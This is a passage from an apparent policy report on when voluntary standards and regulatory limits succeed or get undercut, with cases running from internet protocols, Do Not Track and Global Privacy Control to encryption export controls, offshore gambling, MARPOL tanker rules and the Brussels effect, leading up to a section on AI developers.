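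The rival protocols, TCP/IP, came out of research for the US Defense Department. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, stresses how much the state did: the defence research agency DARPA set the agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols, and universities built the technical foundations. On 1 January 1983, the department had the computers on its ARPANET network switch to TCP/IP. There were only a few hundred of them, all funded by the department, so they could switch together.

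Governments then backed OSI. A 1987 European Community law required public bodies to specify OSI standards in large purchases. From August 1990, US federal agencies that bought network equipment had to ask for OSI support, and the Defense Department itself planned to switch to OSI. But an agency could satisfy the American rule by buying a product that included OSI and then running TCP/IP on it. Many did, because the people they wanted to reach were using TCP/IP. The internet grew from about 80,000 connected computers at the start of 1989 to about 1.3 million four years later. In 1995, the US government dropped the OSI requirement.

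The two camps also wrote standards differently. OSI standards went through ISO's national bodies and formal ballots. The IETF, which took charge of the internet protocols after 1986, has no national delegations or formal membership. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) explains that the IETF works mainly through mailing lists and three meetings a year, all open to anyone.

The chair of an IETF working group looks for "rough consensus" and doesn't count votes. At meetings, the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge how widespread the objections are. A good technical objection needs an answer even if only one person raises it. The other requirement was "running code". A specification could not reach the later stages of approval until at least two independent teams had built it and shown that their versions worked together. The finished documents were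 free, whereas ISO charged for its standards.

Both phrases come from a talk that the engineer David Clark gave at an IETF meeting in July 1992, in which he also rejected "kings, presidents and voting". The internet was running short of addresses, and a few weeks earlier the board that oversaw its architecture had proposed replacing part of TCP/IP with an OSI protocol. IETF participants revolted, and the board backed down.

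OSI's committees had the harder job of settling the details before anyone had much experience running large networks of this kind. When delegates could not agree, they often put every option into the standard. OSI ended up with five classes of transport protocol and two incompatible ways for a network to carry data, so two products could follow the standards and still fail to work together. Governments had to publish further documents that picked one set of options.

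TCP/IP had serious faults too, but its users could find and fix them. In October 1986, congestion cut the speed of a link between two sites in Berkeley from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Engineers responded by changing how computers slow their transmissions when a network is crowded.

Clark describes the right time for a standard as a lull between a burst of research and a burst of commercial investment. Nobody understands the problem well enough before the lull, and after it firms have spent too much on their own designs to change. Mueller and Yoo describe a related tension, in which detailed specifications give clear guidance but go out of date sooner when a technology moves fast. The lull is much easier to recognise afterwards. TCP/IP was fixed too early in one respect, since its addresses were too short. Decades after the IETF approved a longer format, much of the internet's traffic still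 uses the old one.

The contest supports the claim that a network standard can spread and last without penalties for leaving. It also suggests that official orders do not easily move users away from a network that has already tipped. It offers much less support for the idea that committees find coordination easy, since the committee that sought worldwide agreement lost.

### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) became known for compatibility standards, such as the formats that let any browser display any web page. Its attempts at privacy standards were less successful. The first, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, dates from 2002, and W3C later abandoned it as too complex, according to PPC Land's *Explaining GPC*.

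Do Not Track was much simpler. A user ticked a box in the browser's settings, and the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to its requests to websites. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari offered the setting by April 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012. In September 2011, W3C set up a working group to turn the idea into a standard, with browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy campaigners taking part.

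The group divided the work between two documents. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines the signal and the ways a website can answer it. It leaves open what a company must do when it receives the signal, which *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) covers.

Under the compliance document, a website could keep collecting data about its own visitors and using it to choose their advertisements. It could not pass that data to outside companies that the document barred from collecting it themselves. The document placed most of the burden on those third parties, especially advertising companies whose code runs on many sites. When such a company received the signal, it had to stop linking a person's activity across sites and stop using identifiers that singled the person out. It could make exceptions if the person consented, if it had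 permanently anonymised the data, or for four limited purposes: capping how often someone saw the same advertisement, billing, security and fixing faults. A company that ignored the signal was supposed to say so and publish its reasons.

The first document was a compatibility standard and the second was a limit. Browser makers could easily add the signal and advertise it to customers. An advertising company that obeyed would lose the browsing histories that made its advertisements more valuable, while a competitor that kept collecting them could offer better targeting to the same clients. Users got the benefit, much like the people on the lakeshore in the earlier example.

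The cost of honoring Do Not Track depended on how many people sent the signal. In 2012, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send it by default. Advertisers objected that a default was not a choice. The specification supports that objection, since it requires the signal to reflect a deliberate decision by the user.

As more people used the setting, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry coalition, proposed changing what the signal covered. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the proposal would have restricted companies from keeping the addresses of pages a person had visited, but still allowed them to collect and use that person's presumed interests, such as "interested in travel". The working group rejected the proposal in July 2013, after nearly two years of discussion, thousands of emails and eight face-to-face meetings.

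Members then began to leave the group. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford privacy expert, resigned, and Stanford CIS's *Digital Advertising Alliance Exits Do Not Track Group* quotes his complaint about "the lack of a viable path to consensus". MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative* (2013) reports that Peter Swire, an experienced negotiator who had joined as co-chair to broker a deal, left for a task force on the National Security Agency's data collection. The DAA withdrew on 17 September. Mastria (2013), writing for the alliance, told W3C that the DAA no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution.

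The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, blamed the advertisers. It argued in *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* that work on Do Not Track would have finished a year earlier if advertisers had really wanted to give consumers more power.

In a poll of the group that autumn, 43 participants responded and another 66 did not vote. *International e-news* (2013) reports that a small majority of those who answered wanted to continue in some form, but nearly half had no confidence in the process. According to Consumer Watchdog, Microsoft and two of the three co-chairs favored continuing. ISO and IEC would be unlikely to call this consensus, since the advertisers, plainly an important group, had left.

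Those who remained worked for five more years and finished both documents. By 2018, all the major browsers could send the signal (W3C, *Do Not Track and the GDPR*, 2018), but few of the companies receiving it had adopted the compliance rules or seemed to be planning to. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. In announcing the closure, Jia (2019) explained that adoption had not progressed.

### Global Privacy Control

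In 2018, California gave its residents a legal right to tell businesses not to sell their personal information. Using that right on one website after another was impractical, so in 2020 a coalition of researchers, browser makers, newspapers and campaigners proposed a signal called Global Privacy Control (GPC). As with Do Not Track, the browser adds a header to its requests, in this case "Sec-GPC: 1", which asks a business not to sell the user's data or share it with third parties. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) states that the signal is meant to work with laws that make such requests enforceable. California has required businesses to honour GPC since January 2021.

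Ignoring the signal could now cost a company money. PPC Land lists a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora in 2022 and a $2.75 million settlement with Disney in February 2026. Google's advertising products detect GPC in the states where it applies and switch to non-personalised advertisements. The standard's proposers reported in W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the file of a technical review, that Amazon received about 349.5 million opt-out requests in 2025, mostly from visits with GPC already on. They also reported that more than 385,000 websites had published a file declaring support by August 2026.

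That file is easy to publish, and PPC Land points out that it shows only that a site knows about the signal. Actual compliance is much worse. In March 2026, the auditor webXray tested 7,634 popular sites from a California address with GPC switched on, and 55 percent of them still set advertising cookies.

Some of these sites may be trying to comply. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Proposes Amendments to Strengthen Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance* (2026) quotes the trade group TechNet as saying that smaller businesses often rely on outside suppliers and can find the signal hard to process even when they mean to honour it.

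Still, the penalties are small. PPC Land lists five California penalties over opt-outs between August 2022 and February 2026, totaling $7.95 million. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, estimates that its latest proposal covers about 50,000 businesses, so those penalties come to roughly $160 per business. That figure leaves out other penalties, private lawsuits, legal fees and bad publicity. But a company that doubts it will be caught can still expect to gain by ignoring the signal, like the holdout in the ten-firm example.

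Browser makers also treated GPC differently from Do Not Track. All the major browsers offered Do Not Track within about two years, when no company had to obey it. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo adopted GPC, but Chrome, Edge and Safari, which have most of the desktop market, had still not adopted it more than five years after its launch. Then California passed the Opt Me Out Act, which requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027 (BCLP, *California’s Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Is Coming*, 2026).

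Microsoft began adding Global Privacy Control (GPC) to Edge in autumn 2026, at first only for users in the United States, while Google was still testing it in an experimental version of Chrome (Chip.pl, *Lepiej późno niż wcale?*, 2026). In November, Heer found the setting in a test version of Safari (*Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, 2026). Chrome will probably show its switch only where the law requires it (Cubbins, *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, 2026).

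A likely reason for the delay is that Google and Microsoft sell advertising, and a signal costs an advertising business more once companies have to obey it. This explains Apple's delay less well, because Apple earns most of its money from devices.

GPC is still a draft at W3C. In October 2026, W3C reviewers said they were "satisfied, but with concerns", one of which was that GPC's close fit with American laws might limit its use elsewhere. *Show Me That You've Opted Me Out* (Pringle, 2026) lists eleven US states that require businesses to honour opt-out signals, though published counts vary. The European Commission proposed making such signals enforceable across the EU, but the member states' governments dropped the idea from their position in June 2026, and the proposal now depends on the European Parliament.

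California is tightening its own rules. Since January 2026, businesses have had to display whether they have processed a visitor's signal. In November, CalPrivacy voted to advance amendments that would clarify that sites must honour the signal before setting any tracking cookies. The amendments could take effect by mid-2027, according to The Legal 500's *Proposed CCPA Regulations Advanced By CalPrivacy* (2026).

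Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes Do Not Track's failure to the lack of enforcement. The W3C reviewers also saw the law behind GPC as the main difference between the two signals. This is the closest case here to a controlled comparison, because the same kinds of companies received nearly the same signal, first without a law and then with one. The comparison is imperfect because GPC is simpler and concentrates on selling and sharing data, whereas Do Not Track also restricted what third parties could collect for themselves. Public attitudes to privacy may also have changed between the two.

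### How much the cases can show

| Case | What a party gained by joining | What a holdout gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph union | Messages that crossed borders easily | Very little | A lasting union without penalties |
| Ship-to-shore radio | Contact with any coast station | For Marconi, a hold on its customers | A treaty that required connection |
| Spectrum and telecommunications | Less interference, calls abroad | Little, since each state needed the others | Regimes whose terms followed power |
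| Broadcasting and remote sensing | For the strongest states, almost nothing | Freedom to transmit and observe | No regime |
| Internet protocols | Access to everyone already connected | Little once the network had grown | Near-universal use, despite official support for OSI |
| Do Not Track | For advertising companies, almost nothing | Revenue from targeted advertising | Browsers sent the signal and few companies obeyed |
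| Global Privacy Control | Less risk of penalties and lawsuits | The same revenue, minus any penalties | Partial compliance |

The pattern gives the argument some support, but patterns are easy to find in so few cases. These cases are well known because of how they ended, and the incentives in the middle columns are easier to identify with hindsight. Many proposed compatibility standards attracted no users and left little trace, so any list of famous examples makes coordination look easier than it is.

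Writers on AI face the same problem of selection. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. He concluded that none was a perfect analogue. Mueller and Yoo cite the success of standards in earlier digital technologies to argue for governing AI through private standards, but that record also includes Do Not Track.

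A limit may still hold voluntarily if those who follow it give up little and the people it protects can retaliate. Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The large search engines generally obeyed for many years, though no law made them. They lost little by skipping those pages, and a site could try to block a crawler that ignored the request.

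The cases show that a respected standards body and a workable specification are not enough to make companies give up revenue. Do Not Track had both, along with support in every major browser. The cases provide much less evidence about how large a penalty has to be, except that the penalties California had imposed by March 2026 were too small or too rare to stop most of the sites webXray tested.

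## When can one permissive country undercut a rule?

California could fine Sephora because the company sells to Californians and wants to continue. A company with less to lose can look for a country with weaker rules. Economists use the term regulatory arbitrage for moving or restructuring an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. Opponents of a limit often argue that a single permissive jurisdiction, a country or state that allows what others restrict, is enough to make the limit pointless. That has happened, but some rules have survived dozens of such jurisdictions, and a few have spread from one strict country to most of the world.

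### The firm's choice

Suppose a firm earns 60 million a year in a country that is about to introduce a rule. Complying would cost 20 million a year, while moving to a permissive country would cost 5 million a year, with the one-off expense spread over time. The firm complies if that costs less than moving plus the profit it would lose in any market the move closed to it.

If the rule bans a cheap, dirty process in the country's factories but does not cover imports, the firm can move abroad and keep selling to the same customers. Complying would cost 20 and moving would cost 5, so it leaves. If the rule instead bans the sale of products that fail some test, the firm can't sell a failing product to those customers wherever it is made. Leaving would now cost 65, so the firm complies.

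| | Comply | Move and ignore the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on where production happens | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 − 5 = 55 |
| Rule on what may be sold | 60 − 20 = 40 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

A rule on sales can still fail if the market is small. A firm that earned only 12 million in the country would lose 17 million by leaving, including moving costs, which is less than the 20 million it would spend on complying. The rule can also fail if the authorities can't block enough sales from abroad. If the firm moves but keeps selling in the country, and the authorities block a quarter of its sales, it loses 15 million in profit and 5 million in moving costs, the same as the cost of complying. If they block less than a quarter, the firm does better by moving. Customs officers may well be able to stop a quarter of the cars a firm ships, but they have little chance of blocking that share of its software sales.

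Governments can't always regulate sales instead of production, because a finished product may not reveal how it was made. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett points out that two identical products from the same country can have very different carbon footprints, depending for example on the source of the factory's electricity. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had the same problem. They intended to ban trade with countries outside the treaty in ozone-depleting chemicals, goods containing them, and goods made with them but not containing them. Experts judged the third ban impracticable, and the parties never adopted it.

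### Undercutting without moving

A rule can lose its effect even if no firm relocates, because foreign competitors under weaker rules can take customers from the firms that comply. Production then gradually shifts abroad. Barrett calls this "trade leakage" when the rule limits pollution. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited only the emissions of industrialised countries. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) cites an estimate that the treaty cut those countries' domestic emissions by 7 percent but, after accounting for trade leakage, had at best no effect on emissions worldwide.

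The Montreal Protocol limits leakage by covering consumption as well as production. It defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. A government therefore can't meet its limit by closing a chemical plant and buying the same chemical from a neighbour.

Governments may also weaken a rule, or never adopt it, because they fear that firms will move or that imports will replace domestic goods. Barrett reports that this fear was part of the reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Canada and Japan then had the same fear about American competitors, and agreed to ratify only after winning generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land. Even Sweden, which Barrett says arguably had the most developed climate policy of any country, gave energy-intensive industries relief from its carbon tax.

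This effect is hard to measure because if a government never adopts a rule, there is no record of firms leaving to avoid it. Firms also have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to leave. In the example above, a firm facing the rule on sales would be 45 million better off complying than leaving, but threatening to leave costs it almost nothing and might get the rule withdrawn.

### Encryption

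Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the United States, it was almost entirely a government activity until the 1970s. Publicly funded academics then invented methods that ordinary companies could use, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to limit their spread. According to Vermeer, the agency failed to stop the funding, and it warned the organisers of an academic symposium that their meeting would violate arms-export rules. After a public row, the agency and the universities agreed in 1979 on a limited review of research papers. That agreement broke down once a mass market for encryption developed.

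In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could collect both halves and listen in. The standard was voluntary, but the administration hoped its own purchases would make the chip cheap and common enough for everyone else to adopt.

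Few buyers adopted the Clipper chip. Foreign companies had no reason to buy encryption that the American government could decrypt, and criminals could use something else. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a way to use the chip's encryption while disabling the part that gave investigators access. The government abandoned the project within about three years of announcing it.

American export controls on encryption were compulsory. The law classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home were vastly harder to guess. Netscape, then the leading browser maker, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit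 version for export. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 computers to break a message encrypted with the export version in eight days.

Foreign companies supplied the strong encryption that American export rules restricted. In South Africa, Mark Shuttleworth's company Thawte sold security products for websites to customers around the world, and an American competitor bought it in 1999 for $575 million. That year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies began to work around the rules. RSA Data Security, one of the best known, opened an Australian subsidiary whose engineers could write strong encryption without an American export licence.

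The methods were in published journals, and working code soon followed. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies were abroad within days. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules covered software on a disk but didn't stop anyone from mailing a book overseas, so volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later edition and rebuilt the program.

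In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Court rulings that treated code as protected speech further weakened the government's position, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the controls. Vermeer finds some evidence that the controls had caused American software companies to lose a significant share of the market.

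Vermeer thinks the controls very likely did limit the global spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and American companies made the browsers. So the controls probably helped the NSA read ordinary traffic for some years, but were much less useful against the spies and terrorists who had the most reason to look for an alternative.

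The export controls also did lasting damage. Programmers had built a weak "export-grade" encryption option into software sold worldwide, and much of that software still had it after the law changed. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick many websites and browsers into using it. Vermeer connects the same practice to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard that emergency services use.

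### Online gambling

In the mid-1990s, Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, began licensing companies that took bets over the internet. Most of the customers were American, although US federal law prohibited taking sports bets by wire across state lines or from abroad. By its own count, Antigua had 119 licensed operators with about 3,000 employees in 1999.

The United States could punish the people who ran these companies only if it could arrest them. Jay Cohen, an American who had co-founded an Antiguan betting site, flew home to fight the charges, and a court sentenced him to 21 months in prison in 2000. His colleagues stayed in Antigua, and the site continued to operate.

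Antigua took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003, arguing that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services, and won on that point. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a country may restrict remote gambling to protect public morals. But they found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike, since a federal law on horse racing appeared to let American firms take remote bets. When the United States didn't change its law, Antigua asked to retaliate by up to $3.4 billion a year. An arbitrator allowed it to suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year.

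The ruling shows that trade law can partly support a permissive country, but the ruling made little practical difference. The United States began withdrawing gambling from its trade commitments, and an island economy had few ways to put pressure on a country it depended on for tourists and imports.

Payments mattered more than either the prosecutions or the trade case. A bettor in Ohio can reach a website in Antigua without anybody's permission, but has to get money there and back, and in the early 2000s that usually meant using an American bank or card. New York's attorney general persuaded Citibank to block online gambling transactions on its credit cards in 2002. Antigua said that by 2003 its industry had shrunk to 28 operators and fewer than 500 employees, and it blamed American enforcement. In October 2006, Congress made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept most kinds of payment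 for unlawful online bets, and told regulators to make banks and card networks block those payments.

PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar and listed on the London Stock Exchange, earned about three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. Its shares lost more than half their value in a day, and it stopped serving American customers as soon as the president signed the law. The following January, US authorities arrested two founders of Neteller, a payment company on the Isle of Man that many gambling sites used. Neteller left the American market too and later forfeited $136 million.

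PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, both privately owned, kept their American players and gained many of PartyGaming's. According to an indictment in April 2011, they got money past the banks by disguising it as payment for goods such as jewellery and golf balls. Prosecutors seized their web addresses, and PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Gambling companies could move abroad at almost no cost, so the United States had to raise the share of their sales that it could block. This drove out companies with shareholders and a reputation to protect, but those with the least to lose stayed longest, so Americans who kept betting did so with less trustworthy firms. Full Tilt, for example, owed its players hundreds of millions of dollars that it didn't have. Some offshore sites still take American bets, often in cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank. They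 now compete with legal sites, because most states have allowed sports betting since the Supreme Court struck down a federal restriction in 2018.

### Ships that choose their own law

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country where its owner has registered it, and that country is mainly responsible for regulating it. Many countries run "open" registries, which accept ships with no other connection to the country. Critics call these flags of convenience. In 1922 an American company re-registered two passenger liners in Panama so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage.

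Shipowners can change a ship's flag mostly by filing paperwork, so it seems that no limit on shipping could be enforced. In *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, a study for the OECD, Crist (2003) reported that some flag states treated their registry purely as a source of income, and that others lacked the staff to check their fleets. Many flag states leave inspections to private classification societies, some of which inspect less thoroughly to keep clients.

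Oil pollution is an unusually good test because governments tried two kinds of rule on the same ships at the same time. As the political scientist Ronald Mitchell explains in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), a tanker that had delivered its cargo used to fill some tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others. Oil clinging to the tank walls mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching the next port. The residue was only about 0.4 percent of the cargo, but on an average tanker that came to 400 tons a voyage. Together, tankers released a million tons or more each year.

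The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) limits these discharges. Within 50 miles of land, a tanker may release only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. Mitchell's average tanker carries about 100,000 tons, so its limit for the voyage is less than 7 tons of oil, instead of the 400 tons it would otherwise release.

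Oil companies supported these limits, which were cheap to meet. The limits were also hard to enforce, because someone had to catch a ship discharging oil, usually from the air, and then persuade a court to convict. A coastal state could prosecute a ship for leaving a visible slick near its shore, but only the flag state could prosecute for exceeding 60 litres a mile. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries could spot a tanker that had broken the limit for the whole voyage, since it would arrive with suspiciously clean tanks, but those countries had little reason to delay their own customers. According to the National Academies, the law of the sea generally gives a flag state's legal action precedence over a case brought by a port or coastal state, unless the flag state has repeatedly neglected its duties or the coastal state has suffered major damage.

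MARPOL also requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks keep seawater out of the cargo tanks, and crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and newer ones needed both. Most shipping states objected. Segregated ballast added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful operation under the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil a voyage. Mitchell says these states accepted the equipment rules largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

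Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) finds that tanker owners complied with the equipment requirement far more than with the discharge limits, even though the equipment requirement was more expensive. By 1991, 94 percent of large tankers built before 1980 had one of the two systems. Among those built from 1980 to 1982, 98 percent had segregated ballast, and 98 percent of newer tankers had both systems. There is no comparable percentage for discharges because most happen out of sight, but oil companies' surveys in the 1970s suggested that many independently owned tankers released far more than 1/15,000 of their capacity.

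Because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, Mitchell attributes the gap to their design. An inspector in any port can see whether a tanker has segregated ballast tanks. If it doesn't, the port can detain the ship, which then earns nothing. Governments could rely on inspectors and classification societies that already existed. Most importantly, the equipment rule stopped violations before they happened, whereas the discharge limits depended on catching them afterwards. A captain could dump oil at night with only a pump, but an owner who wanted a tanker without segregated ballast would have needed a shipyard to build it and a classification society to approve it.

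The legal difference is just as important. Ships have no general right to enter a foreign port, so a country can set conditions of entry for ships under any flag. Ringbom (2023) explains in *Vessel-Source Pollution* that these conditions are easiest to justify for features a ship brings into port, such as hull design. A port state has weaker grounds for punishing what the crew did on the high seas. MARPOL also requires its members to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than their own, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in a country that hasn't joined. Few such countries are left. By June 2021, states representing 99 percent of the world's shipping tonnage had accepted MARPOL's oil rules.

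Barrett also argues that so many countries joined in because technical standards for shipping benefit from network effects, meaning that a ship is worth more if more ports will admit it. Suppose the $5 million equipment opens ports that are each worth $500,000 to the owner over the ship's life. If only six ports require it, the owner avoids them. If more than ten do, the owner installs it, and the ship then meets the requirement everywhere. Past this tipping point, the limit spreads like a compatibility standard, because another country that adopts it turns away very little trade, while a country without it may attract the old ships that other ports refuse.

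The double-hull requirement for tankers followed this course. Industry resisted it until 1989, when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The United States then required double hulls on all new tankers calling at its ports, according to *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (2022), which treats the case as a precedent for space debris. In 1992, the same requirement was adopted by the members of MARPOL, which has been ratified by 150 states with 98 percent of the world's tonnage, including Liberia and Panama.

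Port inspections have only partly solved the problem. Crist estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the world fleet, or 5,000 to 7,500 ships trading internationally, persistently broke the environmental rules. Compliance could cost an old, badly maintained supertanker about $274,000 a year, and it was unclear whether fines were high enough to cancel out the savings from cheating. Inspections were a real threat only in regions that took them seriously.

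Equipment is also only a proxy for the behaviour that regulators care about. Segregated tanks work well because they keep ballast water away from oil whatever the crew does, but other devices do nothing unless the crew uses them. In 2016 Princess Cruises agreed to pay $40 million after engineers on one of its ships used a "magic pipe" to send oily waste around the treatment system and into the sea. Chen argues in *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* that rules meant to stop ships from carrying invasive species have a similar flaw, because they check that a treatment system has been approved but not whether the water coming out of it is clean.

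A port cannot enforce rules on a ship that never needs to visit it. The tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions avoid Western ports and switch between registries willing to accept them. Even these registries depend on others to some extent. The Heritage Foundation's *How Weak Flag Oversight Is Undermining the Legitimacy of Pacific Island States* reports that a group of leading registries expelled the Cook Islands' registry from their information-sharing arrangement for assisting the sanctioned fleet.

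### When the strict rule spreads

DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, concludes from a study of shipping that globalisation may pull standards down but has also created many opportunities to raise them. The political scientist David Vogel had made a more general version of this argument in *Trading Up* (1995). Many people expected free trade to set off a "race to the bottom", in which governments compete for business by weakening their rules. Scholars sometimes call this the Delaware effect, after the state where most large American companies are legally registered. A company can register there without moving its staff or losing customers, so states that want registration fees have to offer terms that managers like.

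Vogel named the opposite pattern the California effect. California began to regulate car exhaust in the 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles, and Congress let it keep stricter standards than the rest of the country. Carmakers could not give up so many customers, so they designed cleaner cars for California. Selling those cars elsewhere was then fairly cheap, and other states gained the right to adopt the same standards. In 1990 Congress brought national rules up to roughly California's level. *Potential impacts of ballast water regulations on international trade* (2020) observes that many federal environmental policies have expanded on a standard that began in one state.

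Unleaded petrol spread between countries in a similar way. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, divide the cost of the change into finding a substitute for lead, modifying engines and converting refineries. The United States switched first, finding a substitute and modifying engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to build engines for unleaded fuel to keep exporting to America, which left other countries with only their refineries to convert. Italy had even done some of this conversion before it changed its law, because German tourists arrived in cars that needed unleaded fuel. Heal and Kunreuther infer that Italy's remaining cost was very low, though they note that nobody had formally studied it.

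Vogel argued that trade raises standards only when the strict market is large and rich. It helps if domestic producers gain from the rule, for example because they can meet it more easily than foreign rivals. The pattern also depends on politics. California needs federal permission for its car standards. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution cancelling the permission for its plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and California sued.

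The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She argues that the EU often regulates companies worldwide without a treaty, and sets out five conditions for this. The market must be large enough that companies won't abandon it. The regulator needs the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would follow some other country's. They must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. And companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat the strict market separately, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

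The last condition determines whether a firm that obeys a rule in Europe also applies it everywhere. Suppose the firm in the earlier example complies in the regulated market and also sells elsewhere, where compliance would cost another 6 million a year. If running two versions of the product costs 10 million, the firm saves 4 million by giving everyone the strict version. If running two versions costs only 2 million, the firm keeps them separate, and customers elsewhere get no benefit from the European rule.

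The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) meets the first four conditions well. It covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, so a company cannot escape it by moving its servers to a permissive country. In 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites and found that the sites, including those the law did not bind, reduced their connections to outside technology providers after it took effect.

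Other governments also responded to the GDPR. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and Japan added safeguards for European data to obtain that status in 2019. Brazil passed a law in 2018 that closely resembles the GDPR. By 2023, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf had counted more than 160 countries with data privacy laws.

That total is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 120 countries already had such laws in 2017, before the GDPR applied, though an older European directive had influenced many of them. A law may also do little if nobody enforces it. And personal data turned out to be quite divisible. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which put them beyond the law's reach.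 Several American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European visitors. They were like the firm that earns 12 million and finds compliance too expensive.

The EU has also faced pressure to loosen its own rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of the GDPR, arguing mainly that European companies needed simpler rules to compete.

On this evidence, the GDPR easily reached foreign companies that wanted European customers. It changed how they treated people elsewhere mainly when running separate systems was inconvenient and the extra data was worth little. Facebook, which earns its money from data, found it worthwhile to treat European users differently from others.

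### Conditions for undercutting

Four questions help to predict whether a permissive country will undercut a limit.

- How easily can the activity move? A ship's registration moves with some paperwork and an aluminium smelter with a great deal of money. Barrett notes that countries rarely trade electricity across borders, which is why many have been willing to regulate their power stations when they would not regulate their steelworks.
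- Does the harm cross borders? A town that bans a smoky factory gets cleaner air even if the factory reopens abroad, although the new neighbours may suffer. A country that drives out a source of carbon dioxide gets no such relief, because the gas warms the climate equally from anywhere. Online betting is similar, since the losses stay with the bettors at home wherever the company goes.
- Is one holdout enough to cause the whole harm? If a small country ignores a climate treaty, the others still get nearly all the benefit of their own cuts, apart from leakage. Smallpox was different. As long as the virus circulated in a single country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Strong encryption was closer to smallpox, because one published copy could supply the world.
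- Does the regulator control something that the activity needs? It may be a market, a port or a payment system. It can also be a scarce input or a small group of suppliers. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, cites research that contrasts the few factories making ozone-depleting chemicals with the millions of people who could trade in endangered species. The wildlife treaty has been much harder to enforce.

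The answer to the third question determines how firm the regulator's control has to be. If ports catch nine out of ten tankers that would otherwise dump oil, the sea receives roughly a tenth as much. Catching nine out of ten copies of an encryption program at customs can achieve much less, because the person who gets the tenth copy through can duplicate it for the other nine.

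## Do AI developers adopt voluntary standards?

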